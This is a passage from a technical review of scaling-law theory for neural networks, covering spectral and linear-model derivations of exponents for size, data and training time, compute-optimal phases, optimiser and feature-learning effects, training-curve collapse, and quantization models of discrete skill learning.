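Cui and colleagues added noise to the labels of real datasets and estimated a and b separately from the learning curves. Without a ridge, the predicted plateaus appeared for MNIST and for images of clothes. With the best ridge, the test was weaker because noise changes small exponents very little, from 0.36 to 0.26 and from 0.07 to 0.065.

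Noise also makes the two exponents unequal. Unlimited data average out the noise, so α_N remains a − 1, but α_D falls to (a − 1)/a. Text is noisy in the sense that the next token is partly unpredictable. If the linear theory applied directly to the refitted Chinchilla law, the parameter exponent of 0.35 would imply a data exponent of about 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37.

### More exact treatments, and their assumptions

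Several of these calculations use methods from physics that are not fully rigorous. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues, 2021) proves a formula for the loss with fixed features and normally distributed data. The formula reproduced learning curves on several realistic datasets, even with features from a trained network. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) gives guarantees on the accuracy of such approximations for random-feature models and derives scaling laws from them.

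Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, derived many of the earlier results from one principle. A finite dataset and a finite set of random features both distort the measured spectrum, and on average each distortion has the same effect as changing the ridge. The κ in Bordelon and colleagues' formula is one of these changed ridges.

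Their analysis also shows that the loss can depend on both parameters and data, not only on whichever is scarcer. While the number of examples is still far below the number of parameters, the randomness of the model's features can start to dominate the error and make the loss fall more slowly with data. When the random weights favour some directions over others, the correction for finite width can have an exponent other than the usual 1.

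These derivations of the scaling exponents assume squared error, whereas language models minimise cross-entropy. The two losses behave alike when the predicted probabilities are nearly right, but can differ when predictions are poor. The experiments are on images, artificial data and a table of materials, not on the loss of a language model. The theory also assumes power laws in the spectrum and the target without explaining where they come from. However, Maloney and colleagues note that the spectrum need only resemble a power law over the relevant range to produce the same loss curve.

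The most restrictive assumption is that the features never change. Bahri and colleagues found that the loss fell noticeably faster with features from trained networks than with random ones, so a spectrum computed before training can give the wrong exponent for a network that learns its own features.

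## What do training time and feature learning change?

The fixed-feature results for size and data mostly assume that training has run to completion. Developers of language models stop much earlier, because every extra step uses compute that could have gone into a larger model. Including training time in the theory adds a third exponent, which makes it possible to predict how loss falls with compute. Letting the features change during training can raise this third exponent.

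### The time exponent

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small distance in the steepest downward direction. In a linear model with squared error, it acts on each direction of the kernel separately. The slope along direction k is proportional to the eigenvalue λ_k times the error that remains there, so every step removes the same fraction of that error. With t in units that absorb the learning rate (the size of the steps), the share left at time t is about

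e^(−λ_k t)

The time needed to learn direction k is therefore about 1/λ_k, which grows as k^b when the eigenvalues follow λ_k ∝ k^(−b). For b = 1.5, the 100th direction takes 1,000 times as long to learn as the first.

By time t, gradient descent has learned about n = t^(1/b) directions. As before, the loss that remains is proportional to n^(−(a−1)) when the target's power falls as k^(−a), so

L(t) ∝ t^(−(a−1)/b)

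The time exponent is (a − 1)/b, whereas the size exponent is a − 1. A model with N features can represent N directions but takes about N^b time to learn the last one. Since b must exceed 1 for the eigenvalues to have a finite sum, loss normally falls more slowly with time than with size.

Take a = b = 1.5. The size exponent is 1/2 and the time exponent is 1/3, so halving the loss takes four times the features and eight times the steps. Compute is proportional to N × t, and the rule 1/α_C = 1/α_N + 1/α_t gives 2 + 3 = 5. The compute exponent is therefore 1/5, and halving the loss takes 32 times the compute. (A time exponent of one third can also arise without any power law in the data, by a different mechanism.) In general,

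α_C = (a − 1)/(1 + b), with N ∝ C^(1/(1+b)) and t ∝ C^(b/(1+b))

### Size, data and time in one model

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, calculated the whole course of training when model size, data and training time are all limited. Their model learns from D examples, using N random combinations of a kernel's features. Model size limits the number of directions learned to about N, data limits it to about D, and training time t limits it to about t^(1/b). The scaling laws for size and data therefore have the same exponent, as before, while the law for time has a different one. Simulations with a = 1.5 and b = 1.25 followed all three laws.

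Early in training, limited model size (N) and data (D) hardly affect the loss. It differs from its value with unlimited resources by an amount proportional to 1/N or 1/D, regardless of the data, as in Bahri and colleagues' variance-limited regime. These differences accumulate, and late in training the loss follows a power law in N or D with exponent a − 1. A single training run can therefore pass from one regime to the other.

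The same accumulation explains what happens when a model sees its examples many times. Training loss and test loss fall together at first because the model needs more than a few steps to fit the peculiarities of individual examples. The gap between them starts at order 1/D and widens gradually, later for larger datasets. If N exceeds D, the training loss eventually falls exponentially while the test loss levels off or rises. Bordelon and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small transformers trained on Wikipedia text. Wider models were always better with 100 million tokens but could overfit with 5 million.

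The model is also relevant to Liu and Tegmark's idea that width helps by averaging many small solutions. With the same total compute, one larger model did better than several smaller ones whose predictions were averaged. Averaging removes only the random part of the error, while a larger model also learns directions that the small ones cannot represent.

The researchers tested the theory by measuring a and b for a Wide ResNet that classified images as animate or inanimate objects. The eigenvalues of its initial kernel fell as k^(−2.0), and the part of the target beyond the first k directions fell as k^(−0.15). These values predict a compute exponent of 0.15/3 = 0.05, which means that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The linearised network, whose features are fixed, matched this prediction. The ordinary network, which changes its features, improved considerably faster.

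### One pass through the data

Developers mostly train language models on each piece of text once or a few times. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses one new example or a small batch, so a single pass makes steps and examples the same resource. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved upper and lower bounds on the loss for this case that agree up to constant factors. When a is at most b, and leaving out logarithmic factors, they amount to

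L − E ≈ N^(−(a−1)) + D^(−(a−1)/b)

This is a sum of two separate terms, like the Chinchilla law, and it holds for any finite N and D.

The proof also resolves a conflict with textbook theory, in which noisy labels add a third term that grows with N and eventually makes larger models worse. D steps of SGD learn only about D^(1/b) directions, however many features the model has, so stopping after one pass has the same effect as a ridge penalty. Noise adds an error of about 1/D for each direction learned, for a total of about D^(−(b−1)/b). If a is at most b, this total is no larger than the data term, so it hardly shows in a fitted curve. For somewhat easier targets, with a between b and b + 1, a smaller learning rate limits the noise, and the data exponent is (a − 1)/a.

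In simulations with a = b = 1.5, Lin and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.54 for model size and 0.34 for data, close to the predicted 1/2 and 1/3. They conjecture that language models follow clean scaling laws because they are underfitted after only one or a few passes over the data.

When a is less than b, one pass over the data learns less than the examples allow. With b = 2 and a = 1.5, the data exponent for one pass is 0.25. If training continues for D^(4/3) steps, the model learns roughly D^(2/3) directions, and both the unlearned part of the target and the noise fall as D^(−1/3). Simulations with these values in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) confirmed that repeated passes make the error fall faster as D grows, as long as the dataset is small relative to the model. Below a certain number of passes, reused examples were as useful as new ones.

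In this theory, the ratio of the size exponent to the data exponent equals b. The original Chinchilla fit gives a ratio of about 1.2, and the refit gives 0.95. So if the linear theory applied to text, the text's spectrum would have b close to 1, near the limit the theory allows.

### The phases of compute-optimal training

The calculation of the compute exponent assumed that the loss has only a time term and a size term. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) analysed one-pass SGD on random features without label noise in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* and found two more terms. The first, proportional to N^(−1) t^(−(b−1)/b), comes from distortion, because random combinations of features scatter a small part of the leading directions over many others, where learning is slow. The second, proportional to t^(−(2b−1)/b), comes from the noise of learning from a few random examples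 at a time.

At the compute-optimal point, two of the four terms balance. Which two depends on a and b, and this divides the possible problems into four phases, two of which have subphases. In terms of a and b, the main ones are:

| Phase | Condition | Terms that balance | Optimal size | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | b > 1, a < b + 1 | Time and size | C^(1/(1+b)) | (a − 1)/(1 + b) |
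| II | b > 1, b + 1 < a < 2b | Time and distortion | C^((a−b)/a) | (a − 1)/a |
| III | b > 1, a > 2b | SGD noise and distortion | C^(1/2) | 1 − 1/(2b) |
| Ib | b < 1, 1 < a < b + 1 | Time and size | C^(1/2) | (a − 1)/2 |
| IVa | 0.59 < b < 1, a > b + 1 | SGD noise and size | C^(1/2) | b/2 |

Phases Ic and IVb cover still flatter spectra, and there the optimal size follows other powers.

The optimal model size grows as the square root of compute in phases Ib, III and IVa. In phase III, this follows from setting the noise term equal to the distortion term. Their powers of t differ by one, so they are equal when t is proportional to N. In phase Ib, the sum of the eigenvalues grows with the size of the problem as N^(1−b), and the learning rate must shrink by the same factor to keep training stable. Learning the N-th direction then takes N^b × N^(1−b) = N steps, so training time is again proportional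 to model size.

Paquette and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. But the compute exponent must also match that of the refitted Chinchilla law, which is 0.178. Phase III always gives an exponent above 0.5, and phase IVa gives one above 0.29. Only phase Ib can give 0.178, with a ≈ 1.36 and b below 1. The kernels that Cui and colleagues measured on MNIST are in phase Ia, where parameters should grow more slowly than data.

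Near a boundary between phases, the exponents settle only at very large sizes. In one experiment on the boundary between phases II and III, the measured compute exponent was 0.648, against a predicted 0.643. Elsewhere, the exponents were still changing at the largest models that could be trained in a day on one high-end graphics processor. A line that looks straight over a few factors of ten may therefore change slope at larger sizes.

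### The optimiser

A spectrum with b = 1 is realistic for text because of Zipf's law. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, studied a linear model that predicts each token from only the previous one. Its eigenvalues are the token frequencies, so the k-th most frequent token has an eigenvalue proportional to 1/k.

Gradient descent learns frequent tokens first. After t steps it has learned about the 2t most frequent ones, and each token's share of the initial loss is also proportional to 1/k. Adding up these shares gives logarithms. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the fraction of the reducible loss that remains is about

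1 − ln(2t)/ln V

This is not a power law. Reducing the loss to a fraction ε of its initial value takes about ½V^(1−ε) steps, where V is the vocabulary size. For small ε, the number of steps is nearly proportional to V. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, removing half the loss takes about 90 steps, and removing 90 percent takes about 5,700.

Sign descent is a common simplification of Adam, the optimiser behind most language models. It moves every weight by the same distance at each step, however small the slope, so the model no longer learns rare tokens more slowly because they are rare. But each weight eventually oscillates around its best value by about one step. With V weights oscillating for each token, the step size must shrink as 1/√V, so the number of training steps grows as √V. By the formulas of Kunstner and Bach, removing 90 percent of the loss with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens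 takes about 200 steps. Their predictions for both gradient descent and sign descent roughly matched training on real web text.

The advantage reverses when frequencies fall faster than 1/k. Gradient descent then follows a power law in time that does not depend on vocabulary size, while sign descent still needs about √V steps. So the best optimiser depends on the data, and an exponent or even a functional form derived for plain gradient descent may not hold for Adam. The result is for squared error on the training data, with every example used at every step, not for the cross-entropy test loss of a transformer.

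### When feature learning helps

The faster progress of the ordinary Wide ResNet suggests that fixed features miss something important. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, let the features in their model grow or shrink in strength during training. Whether this changes the time exponent depends on the sum

Σ q_k²/λ_k

which, as in kernel regression, is the sum of squared weights needed to represent the target exactly. If the sum is finite, the target lies in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the set of functions within its reach. For power laws, each term is k^(b−a), so the sum is finite when a is greater than b + 1. That is the same as saying that the fixed-feature time exponent, u = (a − 1)/b, is greater than 1. The result is

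- α_t = u if u > 1 (no change)
- α_t = 2u/(1 + u) if u < 1

For very hard targets, with u close to zero, the exponent nearly doubles.

The second formula comes from a feedback loop. As the weights grow, they strengthen the features, which speeds up learning. For a target the kernel can represent, the weights level off and learning speeds up only by a constant factor. For a harder target, the weights keep growing, and the kernel's strength increases as t^(1−v), where v is the loss's new time exponent. Direction k is then learned once λ_k t^(2−v) reaches about 1, so the loss falls as t^(−u(2−v)). Since this must equal t^(−v), v = 2u/(1 + u).

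With a = b = 1.5, u is 1/3 and the time exponent rises to 1/2. The size exponent stays at 1/2, so the compute exponent rises from 1/5 to 1/4, and halving the loss takes 16 times the compute instead of 32. Size and time should now grow at the same rate, as they should whenever a + b = 3 in this regime. For the Wide ResNet's measured spectrum, u = 0.075, and the formula raises the compute exponent from 0.05 to 0.072.

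Feature learning leaves the size exponent unchanged in this model because the features can change in strength but remain combinations of the N initial ones. Without this restriction, even a model with a single feature could learn the entire target. Real networks have no such restriction, so feature learning might improve their size exponents too.

Bordelon and colleagues tested the time exponents on four-layer networks that learned functions on a circle. The kernel's directions are waves in this setting, and the researchers could set a and b by choosing the target and the type of neuron, respectively. In one family of targets, the k-th wave has size k^(−q), which gives u = q − ½ for ReLUs. At q = 1, the exponent should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. The formula fitted well for targets on both sides of u = 1, and it also fitted a network trained on a million generated images of handwritten digits.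 On CIFAR-5M, a collection of generated photographs, the loss first followed the formula and later fell faster, so the network must have gained something beyond stronger versions of its initial features.

These results concern training time. For data, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, analysed two kinds of small network after training. The simpler is a diagonal network, which multiplies each of its inputs by two adjustable weights in succession and adds up the results. All inputs vary equally, so a fixed kernel has no reason to learn any direction before another and would need about as many examples as there are inputs. In the diagonal network, however, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is equivalent to a penalty that favours solutions with few large coefficients. The network can therefore find the important inputs by itself.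 If the target's squared coefficients fall as k^(−a) and the labels are noisy, the loss falls as

D^(−(a−1)/a)

apart from logarithmic factors. This is the rate that the best ridge achieves when the kernel already ranks the directions correctly. A network with quadratic neurons has the same exponent, with D divided by the number of inputs.

The power law appears only over part of the range. With weak weight decay, the loss starts on a plateau, falls with this exponent, rises as the network begins to fit the noise, and finally falls as 1/D. Well-chosen weight decay removes the rise. Defilippis and colleagues assume a power law in the target but not in the inputs. Their equations are proven only for a narrower range of cases, although simulations matched the equations far outside that range.

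### Training curves that collapse

The theories so far predict how the loss depends on N and t. Recent experiments compare entire training curves. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters on chess games and on images converted to tokens. They divided each model's reducible loss by its final value, and training time by its total length. The curves for models of different sizes then lay almost exactly on top of one another.

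When the learning rate declined to zero during training, the curves matched even more closely. For much of training, the curves of different sizes differed by less than the random variation between repeated runs of one size. This is possible because dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels much of the random variation that the run has accumulated.

A short calculation explains the basic effect. Suppose the reducible loss is t^(−μ) + N^(−ν). Compute-optimal training keeps μt^(−μ) equal to νN^(−ν), so at the end of training the time term is always ν/μ times the size term. Writing r for this ratio, the loss at a fraction x of training, relative to the final loss, is

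(r x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

Model size cancels out, so with μ = 1/3 and ν = 1/2, every model's reducible loss an eighth of the way through training is 1.6 times its final value.

Collapse is a sensitive test because it fails if training length grows with the wrong power of model size or if the estimate of the irreducible loss is far off. Qiu and colleagues also prove that curves can collapse this way only if the compute-optimal loss, minus a constant, follows a power law. The collapse they observe is therefore better evidence for a power law than a straight-line fit to a few final losses, although their models span less than a factor of ten in size.

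The calculation assumes a constant learning rate. For other schedules, the researchers added a loss term proportional to the current learning rate and to the noise in the gradient. They found that this noise is proportional to the reducible loss. The ratio between them depends on the fraction of training completed and hardly at all on model size, so changing the schedule reshapes all the curves in the same way. They could not explain why, for cross-entropy, the noise should follow the reducible loss instead of the total loss.

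*Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found the same effect in larger language models, provided that the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed and that the learning-rate schedule and the time over which the optimiser averages its updates scale in proportion to the length of training. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to test scores and the size of the weights, and derived a formula for the shared curve from the theory of convex optimisation, which studies loss surfaces with a single valley. If the curves collapse, the loss at any fixed fraction of training has the same compute exponent as the final loss.

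They used this to forecast the training of MAI-Base-2, a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters, from much smaller models and the first 3 of its 95 recorded losses. The forecast extended about 130-fold in compute and was off by 0.34 percent on average. Most of the loss is irreducible, though, so by Microsoft's own fitted law an error of 0.3 percent in the final loss is about 2 percent of its reducible part. The compute exponent in that law is 0.177, almost the same as the 0.178 of the refitted Chinchilla law.

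The solvable linear models explain collapse when their loss is the sum of a time term and a size term, as in phase Ia, but any other theory that produces such a sum explains it too. Qiu and colleagues take the power laws as given, and Bu and colleagues fit the final losses separately from the shape of the curve. Collapse is therefore evidence for the form of the scaling law, but it can't be used to tell whether the exponents come from a spectrum, feature learning or something else.

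## Do networks learn discrete skills in order of frequency?

In the kernel theories, knowledge consists of directions that a model learns to varying degrees. Much of what a language model learns from text looks more like a list of separate items, such as the capital of Finland, which a model either can or can't name. Several theories assume that knowledge is such a list and derive the scaling laws from how often each item occurs.

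### A learner that only remembers

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, set out to find the simplest model that has a power-law learning curve. Every example contains one feature from an endless list, and each feature has a fixed label. The learner stores all the examples it sees. It labels a new example correctly if it has met that feature before, and otherwise makes an error. If feature k occurs with probability p_k, the chance that D examples all miss it is (1 − p_k)^D. The expected error on the next example is therefore

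Σ p_k (1 − p_k)^D ≈ Σ p_k e^(−D p_k)

Suppose the frequencies follow Zipf's law, with p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)). As in Dębowski's Santa Fe process, with 1 + α in place of 1/β, the learner has met most features up to about rank n = D^(1/(1+α)). The features beyond that rank have a total probability proportional to n^(−α), so

error ∝ D^(−α/(1+α))

According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a theory of human skill based on debugging, assembly and repair work independently produced the same formula.

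The exponent is 0.5 for α = 1 and 0.09 for α = 0.1, and Hutter's simulations matched both values. An exponent this low requires a long tail of rare features. If all m features are equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/m). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. For the first 20,469 words of a real book, the power law fitted reasonably well but not perfectly, because many rare words are equally rare and the vocabulary eventually runs out.

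A single run of this learner is very noisy. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so when the expected error is 1 percent, the standard deviation of a single test is about 10 percentage points, and a smooth curve requires averaging over far more than 100 runs. Most of this noise comes from testing on one example at a time. When Hutter averaged the error over all the steps so far, the exponent stayed the same and the relative noise shrank as D^(−1/(2+2α)), so one long run was enough to produce a smooth curve.

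With squared error, noisy labels add a term proportional to 1/D, which falls faster than the rest of the error and so leaves the exponent unchanged. The model's main weakness is that it never generalises from one feature to another, and Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning. It also has unlimited memory, so it has no exponent for parameter count.

### Memories of limited size

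In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2023) gave such a learner a limited memory. They assign a random vector with d entries to every input and every output. They store each pair by multiplying its output vector by its input vector to get a d × d table of numbers, then adding this table, with some weight, to a single matrix. To recall an output, they multiply the matrix by the input vector and choose the output whose vector best matches the result. Random vectors are only roughly perpendicular, so every stored pair interferes slightly with the others. With equal weights, the matrix can hold about d pairs. If it has to hold many more, the interference makes recall unreliable for all of them.

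The best strategy is to store the d most frequent pairs with equal weight and leave out the rest. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error is then

d^(−α) + D^(−α/(1+α))

This is the sum of a size term and a data term, like the Chinchilla law. Cabannes and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights achieves a better exponent in d. Weighting each pair by its frequency, as a single large training step does, lowers the exponent from α to α/(2(1+α)), or from 1 to 1/4 when α = 1. So even with the same data, the exponent depends on how training weights the pairs in memory. In their experiments with stochastic gradient descent, small steps failed to store rare pairs, while large steps could erase pairs stored earlier.

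The matrix has N = d² parameters but holds only about d pairs, so d^(−α) equals N^(−α/2). *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) describes a more efficient memory, built from a small neural network, whose capacity is proportional to its parameter count, apart from logarithmic factors. It also proves that no memory with a given number of bits can do much better, so the best possible parameter exponent is α.

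*A Tale of Tails* (2024) adds a third limit, a rank beyond which the training data contain no items. This can happen when another model generated the data without the rarest material. The curve then flattens, however much data or memory one adds, because the missing items never appear in training.

### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, extended the idea from stored facts to skills in general. They call the unit of knowledge a quantum. It might be a fact, or an algorithm such as the one for adding two numbers. Their theory has three premises:

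- What a network learns consists of discrete quanta, and the network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which predictions rely on the quanta follow a power law, p_k ∝ k^(−(1+α)).

In the basic version, each token relies on exactly one quantum, and learning any quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has a reducible loss proportional to the total frequency of the remaining quanta, which scales as n^(−α).

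The exponents for size and data depend on what a quantum costs. If each one takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, and

α_N = α

If the network needs τ examples of a quantum to learn it, the last one it learns satisfies D p_n = τ. Then n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), and

α_D = α/(1+α)

With τ = 1, this is Hutter's model. A larger τ makes the curve smoother, because one more or one fewer occurrence of a rare skill matters less. The exponent for training time is the same as for data if the time needed to learn a quantum is proportional to 1/p_k.

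The data exponent is therefore always smaller than the parameter exponent. The linear theory with noisy labels implies the same relation, but the refitted Chinchilla exponents do not fit it.

The loss curve can stay close to a power law even when the gain differs from one quantum to another. Suppose that before a network learns a quantum, it can only guess the relevant token from its overall frequency, with a loss of −ln p_k. The reducible loss is then multiplied by a factor that grows only as the logarithm of n.

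### A dataset with 500 known skills

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset in which the premises about the data hold by construction. Each input has 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 is 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must solve. The other 100 bits are random. The answer is whether the number of ones at three of these 100 positions is odd or even. Each subtask has its own three positions, which the network must discover from examples. They set α = 0.4, so the k-th subtask occurred with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.4).

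The experiments used networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons and datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. The networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent. Because the drops came at different points, the average loss fell smoothly, approximately as a power law in parameters, data and training steps.

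The exponents agreed less well with the theory. For training steps, the theory predicted an exponent of 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. Rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with a learning time proportional to p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1), but this alone would raise the exponent only to 0.35. The finite number of subtasks probably contributes too. After 100 subtasks, the remaining 400 have less than half the total frequency of an infinite tail, so the loss falls faster than the power law. The parameter exponent was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large. For data, the number of subtasks learned grew about as predicted, but the loss exponent was higher than predicted for small α. The researchers suspect this happened because they stopped training before the networks had learned every subtask they could.

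Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *Emergence and Scaling Laws in SGD Learning of Shallow Neural Networks*. In their setup, a network with one hidden layer learns to imitate a sum of many neurons, which respond to perpendicular directions in the input and differ in strength instead of frequency. The network learns each direction abruptly, at a time that depends on its strength. When these strengths follow a power law, the total error still falls smoothly as a power law. The researchers again assumed the power law in the strengths.

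The experiment and the proof together show that discrete learning can produce a smooth scaling law, but neither is evidence that text contains such a list of skills.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

For text, Michaud and colleagues used the public Pythia language models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting token embeddings. Across the six smaller models, average loss fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083. They left out the largest model, which did not fit the curve. If α = 0.083, the frequencies of the quanta should fall with rank k as k^(−1.083).

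To check this, the researchers first had to find quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly. For each one, they computed the gradient, which describes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss on that token. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses the same internal mechanism to predict both. The researchers grouped the tokens by this similarity, and many of the groups made sense, such as one containing numbers that continue a sequence. They then ranked the groups by size. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope of group size against rank on logarithmic axes was about −1.24, compared with the expected −1.08.

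They consider this rough agreement because they estimate the slope's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But an error of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, which covers nearly every exponent reported for language. On the artificial dataset, their method gave a slope of about −1.1 when the true slope was −1.4. The expected slope is also doubtful, because the fit used to calculate it didn't include a term for irreducible loss. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including this term nearly doubles the parameter exponent of Pythia models, which would put the expected slope at about −1.16. That is closer to the measured slope, but the measurement is too imprecise for the improvement to mean much.

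The losses on individual tokens differed from those in the artificial dataset. The loss dropped sharply at one model size for a few tokens, but improved at several sizes for most. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or many. The idea of polygenic tokens lets the theory account for gradual improvement, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because any gradual curve could be the sum of many small steps. The researchers describe the assumption that everything a network learns is discrete as probably their riskiest, and say that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Even the sharp drops could be due to chance, since they had only one training run for each model size.

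### Do individual tokens improve in steps?

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out more than 110 training runs on a mixture of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. In every run they tracked the loss on the same validation tokens, each in its own context. Most of these losses stayed flat, fell within a limited stretch of training and then levelled off. When the researchers repeated training from different random starts, the loss on a given token dropped at about the same time, so the timing is probably not due to chance.

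They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss. The midpoint of the curve is the token's learning time, τ. If all tokens drop in the same way but at different times, the rate at which the average loss falls at time t is

−dL/dt ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(t − τ) dτ

where p(τ) is the distribution of learning times and g is the rate of improvement during an average drop. The formula reproduced the measured rate closely for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It also worked when the horizontal axis was the amount of training data (50 runs) or model size (60 runs) instead of time. The learning times themselves roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and fewer and fewer later on.

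When the researchers replaced every token's drop in loss with the same average drop, the total hardly changed, so the shape of the loss curve comes mainly from when tokens improve and very little from how each one improves. This result is more informative than good S-shaped fits, which would not prove much by themselves because an S-curve of adjustable width can also fit a gradual decline.

They also used the learning times to speed up training. Between steps 2,000 and 3,800, they trained a model on a mixture that gave more weight to texts with many tokens that a model typically learns in that period. Its validation loss fell 11 percent faster than with the original mixture.

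This is good evidence that models learn individual tokens in steps, but the quantization model makes that claim about skills. A model that gradually gets better at arithmetic might get "12 + 7" right early in training and "2534 + 7261" much later, and each answer could appear suddenly even though the skill improved smoothly. A single new skill could also lower the loss on thousands of tokens at once, and one token's drop could be the combined effect of several skills learned at about the same time. Wang and colleagues also measure the distribution of learning times without deriving it from any frequencies, so they explain the power law in the loss by a power law in learning times that still needs an explanation.

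### What determines the order?

In the quantization model, frequency alone determines when a network learns a skill, and no skill affects another. This is too simple even for very small experiments. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The model predicts that the rare task should take ten times as long to learn, but the network made rapid progress on it as soon as it had finished the common one, and needed only about twice as long in total. They call this the domino effect.

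The optimiser causes this. Under sign descent, which approximates Adam, the total loss determines only the direction in which each weight moves. The common task determines nearly all of these directions while its error is large. Once its error is close to zero, the rare task determines them instead, and the steps are the same size as before. This happens only if the tasks share weights. If each task has its own weights, as tokens do in Kunstner and Bach's linear model, sign descent makes equal progress on all tasks at once.

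In the extreme case, each skill takes the same time and the next begins only when the last is finished. The number of skills learned is then proportional to training time, and the loss falls as t^(−α) instead of t^(−α/(1+α)). More generally, if the k-th skill is finished at a time proportional to k^z, the time exponent is

α_t = α/z

Skills learned independently under plain gradient descent have z = 1 + α, while skills learned one after another, like falling dominoes, have z = 1. Michaud and colleagues trained with Adam, and the subtasks in their experiment had z ≈ 1.13 (1.4 × 0.81). Independent learning would have given 1.4.

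When data pass through the model only once, the domino model makes the data exponent equal to the parameter exponent, which fits the refitted Chinchilla values of 0.37 and 0.35 much better. However, *Physics of Skill Learning* also reports new experiments with the 500 subtasks, in which the domino formula did not hold exactly for any setting of Adam. With the best settings, the exponents for both size and time usually lay between α/(1+α) and α. The parameter exponent also changed with the settings, so it doesn't depend on the data alone.

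A skill can also depend on another skill that is part of it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested nine public models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks, at about 20 points in each model's training. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task.

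Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. The rank correlation between two models, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. The models learned copying first, followed by simple string operations. Logic and simple world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The models mostly learned combined tasks after their parts.

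This supports the premise that different networks learn the same things in the same order, even when their training data differ. It doesn't show that frequency determines that order, and the dependence between tasks contradicts the assumption that quanta are independent. Part of the result also has a less interesting explanation. If a model does each of two steps correctly 85 percent of the time, it does both correctly only about 72 percent of the time, so the combined task will cross an 80 percent threshold later even if it involves no further skill. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that the order was consistent only when they used fixed thresholds, not when they measured each model against its own best performance.

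Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency and dependence in one rule. The time needed to learn a quantum is roughly

(difficulty, given what the network has already learned) / (frequency)

A network trained on 64 separate parity tasks of equal difficulty tended to learn the more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. A second experiment used pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task depended on the answer to its "parent". The network learned the parents first when child tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as parent tasks, but it learned most of the children first when they were five times as frequent, apparently by a direct route that did not use the parent. So whether one skill is a prerequisite for another can depend on the mixture of training data,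 and there may be no single ranking of skills that applies to every dataset.

The rule also implies that the original theory should be approximately right when difficulty varies little or varies independently of frequency, because the most frequent quanta still tend to come first. The time exponent is lower than the theory predicts if rare quanta are systematically harder, and higher if they become easier because the network can assemble them from parts it already has.

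### Do all skills cost the same?

The result α_N = α assumes that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. That can't be literally true, and the number may depend on the network's design. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this question by comparing a transformer with a hybrid that has recurrent layers in place of three quarters of the attention layers. Recurrent layers update a fixed-size internal state at each token. They prove that the hybrid can carry out some computations that neither type of layer can perform alone.

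Their extension of the quantization model divides skills into two classes. A network can express some skills with a compact circuit of C parameters. For the others, it has to approximate the answer with something like a large lookup table, which takes C′ parameters and more examples. If a fraction ε of skills belongs to the costly class, and membership has nothing to do with frequency, the average cost of a skill is C + ε(C′ − C). The number of skills learned is still proportional to N, so for skills that end up at the same loss,

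L − E ∝ [C + ε(C′ − C)]^α N^(−α)

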